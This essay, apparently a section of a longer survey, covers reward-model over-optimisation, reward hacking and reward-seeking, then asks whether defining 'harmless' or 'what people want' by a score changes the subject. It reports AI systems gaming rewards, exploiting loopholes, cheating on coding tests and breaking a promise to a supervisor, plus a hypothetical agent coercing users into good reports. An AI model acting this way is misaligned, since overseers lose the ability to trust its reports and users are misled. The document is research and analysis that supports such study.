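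*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts maximising the proxy as hacking only if this does worse than the reference policy. By this standard, taking the best of 30 answers in the earlier example is wasteful but isn't hacking, because average quality is 0.72, against 0.50 for a single sample. Taking the best of 100 is hacking, because average quality falls below that of a single sample.

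### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers can measure how far a reward model's scores are from careful human judgments on a set of test answers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a small error on tested examples from an error known to be small for every policy the system could adopt.

If the error is at most ε for every policy, maximising the score is safe. Let S(π) be a policy's average score and H(π) its true value, let a be the policy with the highest score and b the one with the highest true value. Then

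H(a) ≥ S(a) − ε ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ H(b) − 2ε

The chosen policy is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. But no test on a sample of answers can establish this bound, because the sample comes from one policy. Suppose the score is right except on one kind of answer, which it overrates by 50 points. If the language model writes such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, the average error on its answers is 50/10,000 = 0.005 points. If training teaches the model to always write that kind of answer, the average error becomes 50 points.

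*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to this kind of shift. It periodically refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to comparisons of answers the current language model is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it can't help with answers that appear in none of the comparisons.

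### What limits on optimisation restore

The calculation also shows why it helps to limit how much training changes the probabilities of answers. If training makes no answer more than c times as likely as before, the average error can grow by a factor of at most c. Best-of-n sampling never makes an answer more than n times as likely, so in the example with the overrated answers, the average error for the best of 10 is at most 0.05 points.

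For reinforcement learning, developers usually limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

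Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that optimising without limits can do worse than acting at random. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They assume that learning how good one outcome is tells the designer nothing about any other outcome, or about which outcomes the agent can reach. A safe reward function must therefore identify enough good outcomes that the agent can probably reach one of them. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being reachable, the function must identify about a million good outcomes, and the information required soon becomes impractical.

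People's values are more regular than the theorem assumes. Anyone who knows that flooding one village is bad can work out that flooding the next one is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, but they still assume that knowing the value of one group doesn't help to predict the value of another. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how a competent agent could do more damage than an incompetent one than for predicting what any actual reward model will cause. It also doesn't cover agents that keep learning what people want.

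Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, optimising some proxy to some limited strength does better than acting without any information, as long as some uninformed policies are better than others. The theorem doesn't specify how strong the optimisation should be, so developers have to find out by measuring.

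### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

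The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score for best-of-n sampling followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. Proxies with more parameters or more data did better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early: it kept the model from moving too far, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

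Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the true gain from optimisation is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much the true reward varies between answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Optimising harder raises K, but once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The peak gain grew in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% when the data increase 500-fold.

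A logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Both studies also treated a large network's output as correct and measured how far a small network departed from it. The departure from human judgment may be greater, since people care about things that neither network represents.

The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved on a separate, harder set until about step 240, when its gold score reached 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

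Larger models and better rewards reduce reward hacking without ending it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the best conditions tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a benchmark in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. These rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what counts as an exploit, so the two studies aren't comparable. Comparing the two DeepSeek models is more useful because they faced the same test, although it covers only one family of models.

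Developers can collect new judgments on the trained model's answers and fit the reward model again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the last.

### The reward and the learned goal

Even when the reward function matches the aim, a system can learn to pursue something other than its reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level during training. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin.

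Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere may not fix this. If the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right still collects it at least 99% of the time. Training that maximises average reward and stops within 1% of the best possible result may therefore leave the agent unchanged. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward in a level and the best achievable reward there, and the paper also proves that training avoids the problem if it minimises the agent's largest regret across levels. An agent that always runs right has a large regret in any level where the coin is on the left. The guarantee requires the training levels to include some where running right and collecting the coin call for different behaviour, and someone has to think of those levels.

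A high reward always comes with the approval of the grader, the process that gives the reward. A model might therefore learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, instead of what its developers intended. This is called reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a loophole out of habit without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

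### An experiment on reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its users. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave. If both copies then write code in the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is following the grader and not the users.

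The conflict between the grader and users is essential, because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style might reasonably conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law increased as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

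*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The paper reports how often the model broke its promise.

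| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the researchers trained it on any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often, close to 87% of the time. So believing that the grader rewards finishing didn't make the model less honest, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. Honesty that depends on such a belief may disappear when the belief changes. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

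To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, cheating raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points. In the other, which seemed to have learned cheating less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15. They also trained three models of their own, each to please a particular party, and the method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of the four tests.

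The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The rise was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, although this would not easily explain why the change was concentrated on the grader. The researchers also had to adjust the documents many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model would be weak evidence that it isn't reward-seeking. A more capable model might notice that someone had planted the beliefs.

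Correcting the reward function would not solve this problem. A reward-seeking model trained with a perfect grader could behave perfectly throughout training and still behave differently once it believed nobody was grading it.

### Signs that the score and the aim are diverging

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is that the score rises while independent ratings of the same answers fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats this as a working test but notes that it misses some cases. If an exploit is present from the start, or raises the score without changing quality, the ratings will not fall. Disagreement between evaluators built in different ways can reveal some of these cases.

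Quality can fall while the score and the KL divergence both look normal, so developers also need a separate evaluation. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) says that they often leave this out or run it only at the end of training. The evaluation also has to be independent of the reward model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do essentially the same job, and that both can respond to features that only correlate with quality, such as length.

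There may be earlier signs inside the model. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only in models that could predict what their evaluator would accept. But the model best at predicting this hacked less than some others, so the ability is a reason to look more closely at a model but doesn't show how much hacking to expect. Højmark and colleagues suggest tracking the gap in favour of the grader during training as an early warning, though nobody has yet shown that it is reliable.

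Developers can also repeat the usual accuracy test on answers from the current model. In the best-of-n example, the score misranks about 2% of pairs when the answers come straight from the language model. When each answer is instead the best of 100, about 46% of pairs contain one sound and one flawed answer, and the score misranks all of these.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking at examples with extreme rewards as well, and a few can be enough. In the best-of-n example, someone who reads ten ordinary samples has about a 10% chance of coming across a flawed answer, but someone who reads ten answers that were each the best of 100 is almost certain to find one, provided they can recognise the flaw.

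## Telling a more precise answer from a change of subject

A person needs a standard other than the score to recognise a flaw in a high-scoring answer. A company can lose that standard by redefining a "good answer" as one that its reward model scores highly. "This answer scores well but it's bad" then becomes a contradiction, and nobody can report a flaw in those terms. The company may reply that it has only made a vague word precise, as physicists did with "warmer". Strawson's objection to Carnap is a good starting point for judging this reply.

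### Strawson's two arguments

Philosophers often reduce the objection to the slogan that explication changes the subject, but Pinder finds two arguments in Strawson's essay, one about concepts built for science and one about concepts built to stay close to everyday ones.

Both start from the view that a philosophical problem arises when people reason from ordinary concepts, by steps that all seem sound, to a conclusion they can't accept. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. A plate can't be both warm and cold, and we have no reason to say that just one of them is wrong. So it seems that warmth and coldness aren't properties of the plate at all, which is hard to believe. For Strawson, solving the problem means either finding the faulty step or showing that the conclusion is acceptable, and also explaining what misled us.

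If we now replace "warm" and "cold" with temperature, the puzzle disappears. The plate has one temperature whatever anyone feels, so if Jessica thinks it is high and Luke thinks it is low, at least one of them is mistaken. But this doesn't solve the puzzle, because being wrong about the plate's temperature is not the same as being wrong about whether it is warm, and we still don't know why the original reasoning seemed sound. In Pinder's reconstruction, the puzzle arises because people use "warm" for several purposes, perhaps both to describe the plate and to describe how it feels. They use "temperature" only to describe the plate, so it can't produce the same puzzle. Strawson compared this kind of replacement to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

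The argument applies only to full explication, in which people stop using the old concept for the problem. Someone who measures the plate's temperature and still asks about warmth has not changed the subject.

Strawson's other argument concerns concepts that stay close to the old ones. Suppose a philosopher calls an object "warm*" if a typical healthy person at room temperature would feel warmth on touching it. Then whichever of Jessica and Luke differs from the typical person is wrong about the plate. Neither had seemed wrong, because each had an equal claim to be typical. This may well solve the puzzle, but only if "warm*" is close enough to "warm", and to show that it is, the philosopher has to describe how people use "warm". Strawson thought that anyone who had this description could have used it to solve the puzzle without the new concept. Strawson called such explanations extra-systematic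 remarks, and wrote that they "give life and meaning to the whole enterprise".

A reward model's score also needs this kind of explanation, which comes from comparing it with careful human judgments. But an overseer can't discard the model and keep only the comparison, because the model can score a million answers that nobody has time to read. Strawson's second argument therefore seems too strong for reward models, and there are reasons to think it is too strong in philosophy as well.

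### Carnap, Maher and the externalists

Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a crude pocketknife. A pocketknife is useful for a hundred purposes, but some of them need a special tool. A bacteriologist may use a microtome, which cuts very thin slices for the microscope, and nobody would accuse them of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife properly.

The philosopher Patrick Maher, who defends explication, thinks the analogy fails. Nobody would criticise the bacteriologist, whose problem was never about the pocketknife, but Strawson's philosopher wants to know how to use the pocketknife. As Pinder points out, Carnap's reply works for people with other aims. The astronomers who redefined "planet" wanted an orderly classification of objects in space and were not trying to work out what was puzzling about the everyday word.

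Maher offers a better defence, an argument by analogy from the precise concept to the vague one. Suppose we want to know whether seeing a black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. Maher replaces "supports" with a precise concept from probability theory, and then finds that the question was incomplete, because the answer depends on what else we know. He supposes that we know nothing else, and cites a proof that the general statement, that an F that is G always supports the law that all Fs are Gs, is false under the precise concept. Since that concept has matched the ordinary one in most other cases, the statement is probably false in the ordinary sense too. Finally, Maher translates the proof back into ordinary words to see whether it still convinces us.

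Developers already rely on part of this argument when they expect a reward model that matched raters' choices on the pairs they tested to match on others. But they can't take Maher's last step, because the network gives a score without any reasoning that they could translate into ordinary words and check. They have only the model's past record to rely on, and training can lead to kinds of answers that the record doesn't cover.

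Pinder accepts arguments by analogy but notes that they require people to keep using both concepts. They are therefore compatible with Strawson's first argument, which concerns people who have given up the old concept. But they show that the second argument is overstated, because Maher needed the precise concept before anyone could prove anything about it.

Experiments can test how close two concepts are. Schupbach did this for a formula that measures how well a hypothesis h explains some evidence e:

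(P(h given e) − P(h given not-e)) / (P(h given e) + P(h given not-e))

If the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 when the evidence is true and 0.2 when the evidence is false, its explanatory strength is 0.6. Schupbach showed people balls drawn from one of two urns and asked them after each draw how well each urn would explain the results so far. On average, this formula came closer to their judgments than the rival formulas did. Pinder thinks Strawson could accept the experiment and count it among the explanations that matter most. The same is true of a study that compares a reward model's scores with experts' judgments. Such a study, however good, is evidence about the link between the two concepts, and a company that publishes only the scores leaves out this essential evidence.

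Another reply comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the world and not only on what speakers believe. Carnap said that people who called whales fish were right under the old rules of language. An externalist can say that "fish" always referred to a natural kind that excludes whales, so those people were wrong and zoologists corrected them. On this view, a precise concept can be a better theory of the same thing even if it contradicts much ordinary usage.

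Pinder finds a version of Strawson's worry here too. Anyone who gives up the old concept needs good evidence that the new one refers to the same thing, and may need an independent grasp of that thing to get the evidence. Developers don't have this evidence for "what people want". Nobody has shown that the phrase refers to one thing, and a person's latest request, informed preferences and interests can all differ. So a company can't yet say that, in building its reward model, it discovered what people wanted all along, as zoologists may have discovered what fish were.

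### What has to stay the same

Philosophers now discuss these problems as conceptual engineering, which means assessing concepts and trying to improve them. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, imagines Erika, a philosopher who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism. She first defines free will as the ability to do otherwise, then redefines it as being the sole source of one's actions and concludes that it is compatible with determinism. A critic can object that she has answered a different question. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, observes that debates about conceptual engineering are confusing because the participants start with very different accounts of concepts and meaning.

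Herman Cappelen argues that two speakers can share a topic even if they mean slightly different things. One sign is that a third person can report them both as saying the same thing. If one speaker calls Serena strong for a tennis player and another calls her strong for a celebrity, both have said that Serena is strong.

Belleri objects that such reports are unstable. The United Nations defined torture as inflicting severe suffering to get information or to punish, while a memo from the US Department of Justice required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. If a prisoner's organs failed under interrogation, reports using either definition would state that the prisoner was tortured, and a journalist could say that they agree. But if the prisoner suffered severely without such damage, the two reports would contradict each other.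 A careful journalist might therefore deny that they ever said the same thing. Pinder (2018), in *The Austerity Framework and semantic normativity*, also argues that Cappelen's framework has no adequate answer to objections like Strawson's.

Others think that the subject stays the same as long as the concept keeps its function. Haslanger's example is "family", which now covers more kinds of household but still helps people to keep track of how others organise domestic life, including how they raise children and pass on property. Michael Prinzing goes further and holds that a concept's function makes it the concept it is. Belleri replies that we can describe a function broadly or narrowly. Seventy years ago, "family" also helped to organise domestic life around marriage between a man and a woman, and if we describe its function that narrowly, it has changed.

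Whether a reward function makes "what people want" more precise or changes the subject depends on what the phrase is used for. A score may work very well if the phrase is used to guide the design of assistants. But it can't replace the phrase if people use it to complain that an assistant has failed them, because they may need to say that the score itself is wrong.

Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, finds this pattern in all the attempts to prove that a subject has stayed the same, including Sarah Sawyer's externalist one. The defender describes the subject loosely enough that it survives the change, while the critic uses a stricter description under which it doesn't. Both descriptions are legitimate, so neither side can win. Belleri concludes that conceptual engineers may dismiss the objection in its usual form, but should still prepare for related practical problems, such as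 misunderstandings and disputes that are only about words.

Steffen Koch would drop talk of topics altogether. As Belleri describes his view, topics set no fixed limit on when to revise a concept or when to keep the old word for it, and changes in meaning already explain why people misunderstand each other. This view is attractive because it focuses on the reasons for a change and its effects. But those effects depend on what people were trying to find out, so it helps to know what question they were asking.

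Kocurek argues in *What Topic Continuity Problem?* that whether a new definition changes the subject depends on the question being asked. A child who asks "What is a planet?" while filling in a worksheet wants to know about planets as people currently use the word. An astronomer who asked it in the debate about Pluto wanted to decide how to use the word. A new definition answers the astronomer's question but not the child's. A definition can also be a terrible answer to the astronomer's question without changing the subject. Kocurek compares defining planets as things with green polka dots to answering the question of where to eat by suggesting dinner inside an active volcano.

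Belleri similarly distinguishes semantically conservative inquiries, which don't permit a change in the meaning of their main terms, from semantically progressive ones, which do. A biologist counting the fish in a lake is conducting a conservative inquiry, so doubling the count by redefining "fish" would be no achievement. The astronomers' inquiry was progressive. Belleri argues that a progressive inquiry can survive even a change of subject, because it still aims to answer the original question. There are limits, since a chemist who finds that phlogiston doesn't exist has to drop the question of whether it is toxic. A critic may also argue that an inquiry ought to be conservative, and if the critic is right, the objection applies in full.

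McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, propose that "topic continuity" should cover several things, whose importance depends on who is talking and why:

- communication: whether people still understand each other, avoid disputes that are only about words, and can report what others said before the change;
- representation: whether the word still covers much the same things, and people can still use it to discuss what mattered to them;
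- inference: whether people can still draw the conclusions they used to draw from it.

McPherson and Plunkett use the example of Peter Railton's proposal that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. People who use "good" to decide how to live may care most about whether the new concept can still guide them. People trying to coordinate with others may care most about avoiding confusion. The two groups can disagree about whether Railton changes the subject, and on McPherson and Plunkett's account both can be right.

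This makes it hard to say in general whether a reward function changes the subject, but easier to say for a particular use. We can ask whether anyone still consults the old concept, whether the question allows a new meaning, and who relies on the old one.

### Four uses of a reward function

The same reward function can be used as a model in research, a signal in training, a measure in oversight or the basis of a public claim.

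| Use | Does anyone still consult the old concept? | Does the question permit a new meaning? | Who relies on the old meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model of choice | They don't need to | Yes | Few people, until researchers report the results in ordinary words |
| Training signal | Developers should, when they test the trained system | Yes | Users of the system |
| Measure of success in oversight | The overseer has to | Only if the people the overseer works for agree | Customers, regulators and people the system affects |
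| Claim that a system is "aligned with human values" | Often not | No | Nearly everyone who hears it |

Suppose a researcher fits a utility function to predict whether commuters take the bus or the train. If it predicts their choices well, it serves the researcher's purpose, whether or not "utility" means what commuters mean by "want". Pinder describes a similar case in philosophy, in which the aim is to find good concepts for a whole range of phenomena and hardly any replacement changes the subject. But reporting that commuters want buses would be misleading, because they may take the bus only because they can't afford the train. A council that took "want" in its ordinary sense might then cancel a cheap rail pass on the strength of the report.

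Carnap's microtome reply works best for training, which requires a number to increase but no understanding of anybody's wishes. If a team trains a mathematics tutor by rewarding short hints, and its students learn more and enjoy the lessons, nobody has to believe that students want short hints. The team still uses the old concept if it judges the trained tutor in ordinary terms. If the rewards are badly chosen, the tool is faulty, but the team hasn't changed the subject.

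Strawson's first argument is much stronger in oversight. An overseer has to answer a question that other people have asked, such as whether a bank's assistant treats its customers well. Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 answers a day, and the overseer scores them all and reads 200. The overseer can soundly argue by analogy from the score to good treatment, as long as she reads high-scoring answers as well as low-scoring ones and looks for cases where her reading disagrees with the score. If she stops reading and reports that 99% of customers received good answers because 99% of answers scored above 3, her report is about the score and leaves out customers who were badly treated.

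People can agree to give a word a new meaning for oversight. A food inspector may declare a kitchen clean if a swab has fewer than a set number of bacteria. This is reasonable because evidence links bacteria to illness and the rule is public. A regulator could adopt a threshold for an assistant's scores in the same way, but would need comparable evidence that scores above the threshold go with good treatment. The company being inspected shouldn't be the one to decide that the meaning has changed.

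Changing the subject is most worrying in public claims. People who hear that a system is aligned with human values will probably infer that it won't cheat them, that it cares about more than pleasing its makers, and perhaps that they can trust it with their children. None of this follows from its agreeing with 75% of raters' choices. Listeners still understand "human values" in the ordinary sense, while the company bases its claim on agreement with raters.

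Belleri suggests that people mark a change of meaning in the answer itself, for example by stating how they have redefined "marriage" in the same sentence that says marriages have a certain feature. This works well in a research paper, where readers can see the definition, but badly in an advertisement, because people who repeat the claim will usually leave the definition out. The company would do better to avoid the phrase and describe what it measured, as the InstructGPT paper did when it named the group whose preferences the model had learned.

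Even a vague phrase like "human values" can have clear cases. An assistant that tricks pensioners out of their savings isn't aligned with human values, whatever its raters preferred, and a definition that counts it as aligned has changed the subject. So the public claim can't be defended by saying that "human values" is too vague to have a definite subject. Companies are hardly alone in leaving the term undefined, since most of the 94 papers on value alignment that Smart and colleagues reviewed didn't define values.

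A single project can pass through several of these uses within a week. An engineer notes that the average reward went up, a manager tells the board that the assistant is better, and the press office announces that it is more closely aligned with human values. Each person may be repeating the previous message in good faith, but the same number is now being used to answer a different question, one that no longer permits a technical meaning.

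### If only results matter

A developer may think it pedantic to ask whether the score measures what people meant by "want" if an assistant trained on that score makes their lives better, for example by giving patients better advice.

For training, this is largely right. It can also be right to give up the original question. A team that set out to build an assistant that "does what people want" may find that it can instead build one that reliably finds the cheapest train ticket, and nearly everyone may be happy with the change.

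But someone has to decide which results count. Suppose an assistant for people with insomnia adds forty minutes to their average night's sleep. The developer can measure this without using the reward model or any theory of what people want. Suppose, though, that some users sleep longer because the assistant persuaded them to stop seeing friends in the evening. To judge whether the result is good for them, the developer needs a concept of what they want or what is good for them, which it hoped to do without. If the developer counts only the sleep, it has changed the subject from how people's lives are going to how long they sleep. If it asks users whether they are better off, it is relying on the old concept again.

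Overseers also often have to decide before they can see the results. A pension fund deciding today whether to let an assistant manage its members' savings can't wait thirty years to see how the savings do. It has to rely on a claim about what the assistant will do. If "safe" in that claim means only that the assistant scores well, the fund's evidence is much weaker than it seems, even if everything turns out well.

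The objector's position is strongest when people agree about which results they want and can measure them soon and cheaply. Delivering parcels meets these conditions reasonably well, but "treating customers fairly" does not, because people disagree about what the result would be.

### Fairness, interpretability and animal welfare

Machine learning researchers have already replaced "fair" with several precise concepts. Suppose a lender uses a score to decide on loans for two groups of 100 applicants.

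| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay a loan | 60 | 30 |
| Approved | 60 | 20 |
| Approved and would repay | 45 | 15 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 75% | 75% |
| Share of those who would repay who are approved | 75% | 50% |

The lender can call the score fair because approved applicants are equally likely to repay in either group, while a reliable applicant in group B can call it unfair because reliable applicants in group A are much more likely to get a loan. The lender can't remove this conflict mathematically. When groups repay at different rates, a lender that approves some people who repay and some who don't can't equalise all three of these rates across groups: the repayment rate among approved applicants, the approval rate among those who would repay, and the approval rate among those who wouldn't.

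A dispute like this broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica compared how often the score wrongly labelled black and white defendants as high-risk, while the company behind it compared how often its high-risk predictions came true for each group. Each side had a more precise answer to part of the question. Either would have changed the subject by defining "fair" as its own measure, since that would have settled the dispute by definition. The measures also leave out other questions people were asking, such as whether the groups' different rates reflect past injustice.

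"Interpretable" has had a similar history. A hospital may want an interpretable model so that its doctors can tell when not to trust it. Developers may then define interpretability as having few parts and offer a rule based on five blood measurements. If the doctors don't know why those five matter, they still can't tell when the rule will fail. Counting parts is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure what the doctors need to know. A list of the features that most influenced a prediction doesn't help them either if another method would produce a very different list.

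Animal welfare is a harder case, because the same concept has to serve both science and ethics. A scientist who defines a hen's welfare by its health and stress hormones can measure it, compare farms and find general laws, so the concept is fruitful in Carnap's sense. But people often ask about welfare to find out whether a way of keeping hens is wrong. A healthy hen in a small cage may score well on the scientist's measure, but someone who thinks hens should be able to scratch in the earth and spread their wings will say it fares badly. Pinder cites Joshua Shepherd and James Justus's view that Carnap's account of fruitfulness is inappropriate for normative concepts, and suggests judging a new concept's fruitfulness by the aim people introduced it for. A measure that is fruitful for comparing diseases on farms may be of little use for deciding whether to ban cages.

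The externalist reply has some force here. How a hen is faring is plausibly a fact about the hen, and people may be wrong about it. If hens will push open a heavy door to reach a nest box but not to reach a larger pen, we have reason to revise our ideas about what they need, and doing so doesn't change the subject. Research on what people want can correct us in the same way, for example by showing that they regret purchases they were sure they wanted. The evidence comes from the hens or the people themselves. A farm that defines welfare as compliance with its own checklist has no such evidence, and neither does a company that defines what people want as whatever its reward model scores highly.

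### When "harmless" means whatever raters choose

Suppose a company asks raters to compare pairs of answers about medicines and pick the less harmful one. It trains an assistant on their choices, and defines an answer as harmless if raters choose it. A school that is thinking of letting pupils use the assistant asks whether it is harmless. Five questions help to tell whether the company's definition gives the school a more precise answer or changes the subject.

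1. What did people ask, in ordinary words? The school wants to know whether a pupil who follows the assistant's advice might get hurt.

2. Does their question permit a new meaning? The company can define "harmless" however it likes when it decides what to reward in training. The school hasn't invited anyone to redefine the word, so its inquiry is conservative.

3. Can anyone still say that the new concept gets a case wrong? Under the company's definition, "the raters chose this answer, but it was harmful" is a contradiction. If a pharmacist finds that a chosen answer recommends a dangerous dose, the company can describe this only as a disagreement with the raters. This is a sign that it has fully replaced the old concept.

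4. Where do the two concepts disagree, and how often? The company can have the assistant write two answers to each of 1,000 questions, ask raters to choose between them, and ask pharmacists to check all 2,000. Suppose this is the result.

| What the pharmacists found | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither answer was dangerous | 947 |
| One was dangerous, and raters chose the safe one | 29 |
| One was dangerous, and raters chose it | 15 |
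| Both were dangerous | 9 |

All 1,000 chosen answers are harmless by the company's definition, but the pharmacists consider 24 of them dangerous. Better raters could have avoided 15 of these. They couldn't have avoided the other 9, because both answers in those pairs were dangerous and a comparison can only establish which answer is less harmful.

5. What can the company say in words that the school will understand correctly? It could truthfully report that raters picked the safe answer in 29 of the 44 pairs in which only one was dangerous. That is precise, but it still isn't what the school asked. A pupil will see one answer, with no rater there to choose between two, and 62 of the 2,000 answers were dangerous. So the company should tell the school that pharmacists found dangerous advice in about 3 of every 100 answers, and leave out the word "harmless".

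## How much to replace: scores, written principles and human judgment

Because the company defined "harmless" as whatever raters chose, a pharmacist could not overrule them. The company could instead have treated the raters' choices as evidence about harm and weighed them against the pharmacists' findings, or written down what it meant by "harmless" and had a model apply the text. The three approaches differ in how much the ordinary meaning of "harmless" can still affect the outcome once training has begun.

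### Letting the reward take over

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the strongest case for full replacement. Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. David Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind and has since left to start an AI company, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*).

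Silver and Sutton argue that current training relies too much on human opinion. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice judges whether it sounds good before anyone has followed it. A system trained on such ratings cannot discover advice that works better than experts expect, because the experts will mark it down. Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals that arise in the world after the system acts, such as a user's sleep, a pupil's exam results or the strength of a new material. People can still supply these signals. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

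Mathematics is their best example. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Full replacement loses almost nothing here, because a mathematician who wants a proof of a formally stated theorem wants something the checker will accept.

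A request such as "improve my fitness" has no checker. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward suited to the user's goal. The user reports how satisfied they are, and a second process adjusts the network to raise their satisfaction.

Suppose the reward is 1 point for every thousand steps and 1 for every hour of sleep. The assistant talks the user into a walk at five each morning, which adds 6,000 steps and takes away two hours of sleep, so the reward rises by 6 − 2 = 4. The user reports feeling exhausted, and the second process raises the weight on sleep to 4. The walk now changes the reward by 6 − 8 = −2, and the assistant stops recommending it. One report has changed the advice for every later morning, without the user having to rate any of it.

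In this scheme, the ordinary notion is used only when users consult it to report their satisfaction. Silver and Sutton note that this feedback can also serve as the agent's single overall reward. The reports then become the explicatum, the precise replacement for the ordinary notion, and the system cannot represent a user who is satisfied but badly served.

They also see an advantage for safety. A system told to make paperclips could change its reward at the first signs of human concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and adjust them when somebody games the system. They accept that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

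### Whether feedback can correct the reward

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience in this way, but argues that the proposal would make it dangerous. Every measurement can rise in ways the user would hate. An assistant rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's reported satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently capable agent could force the user to give good reports.

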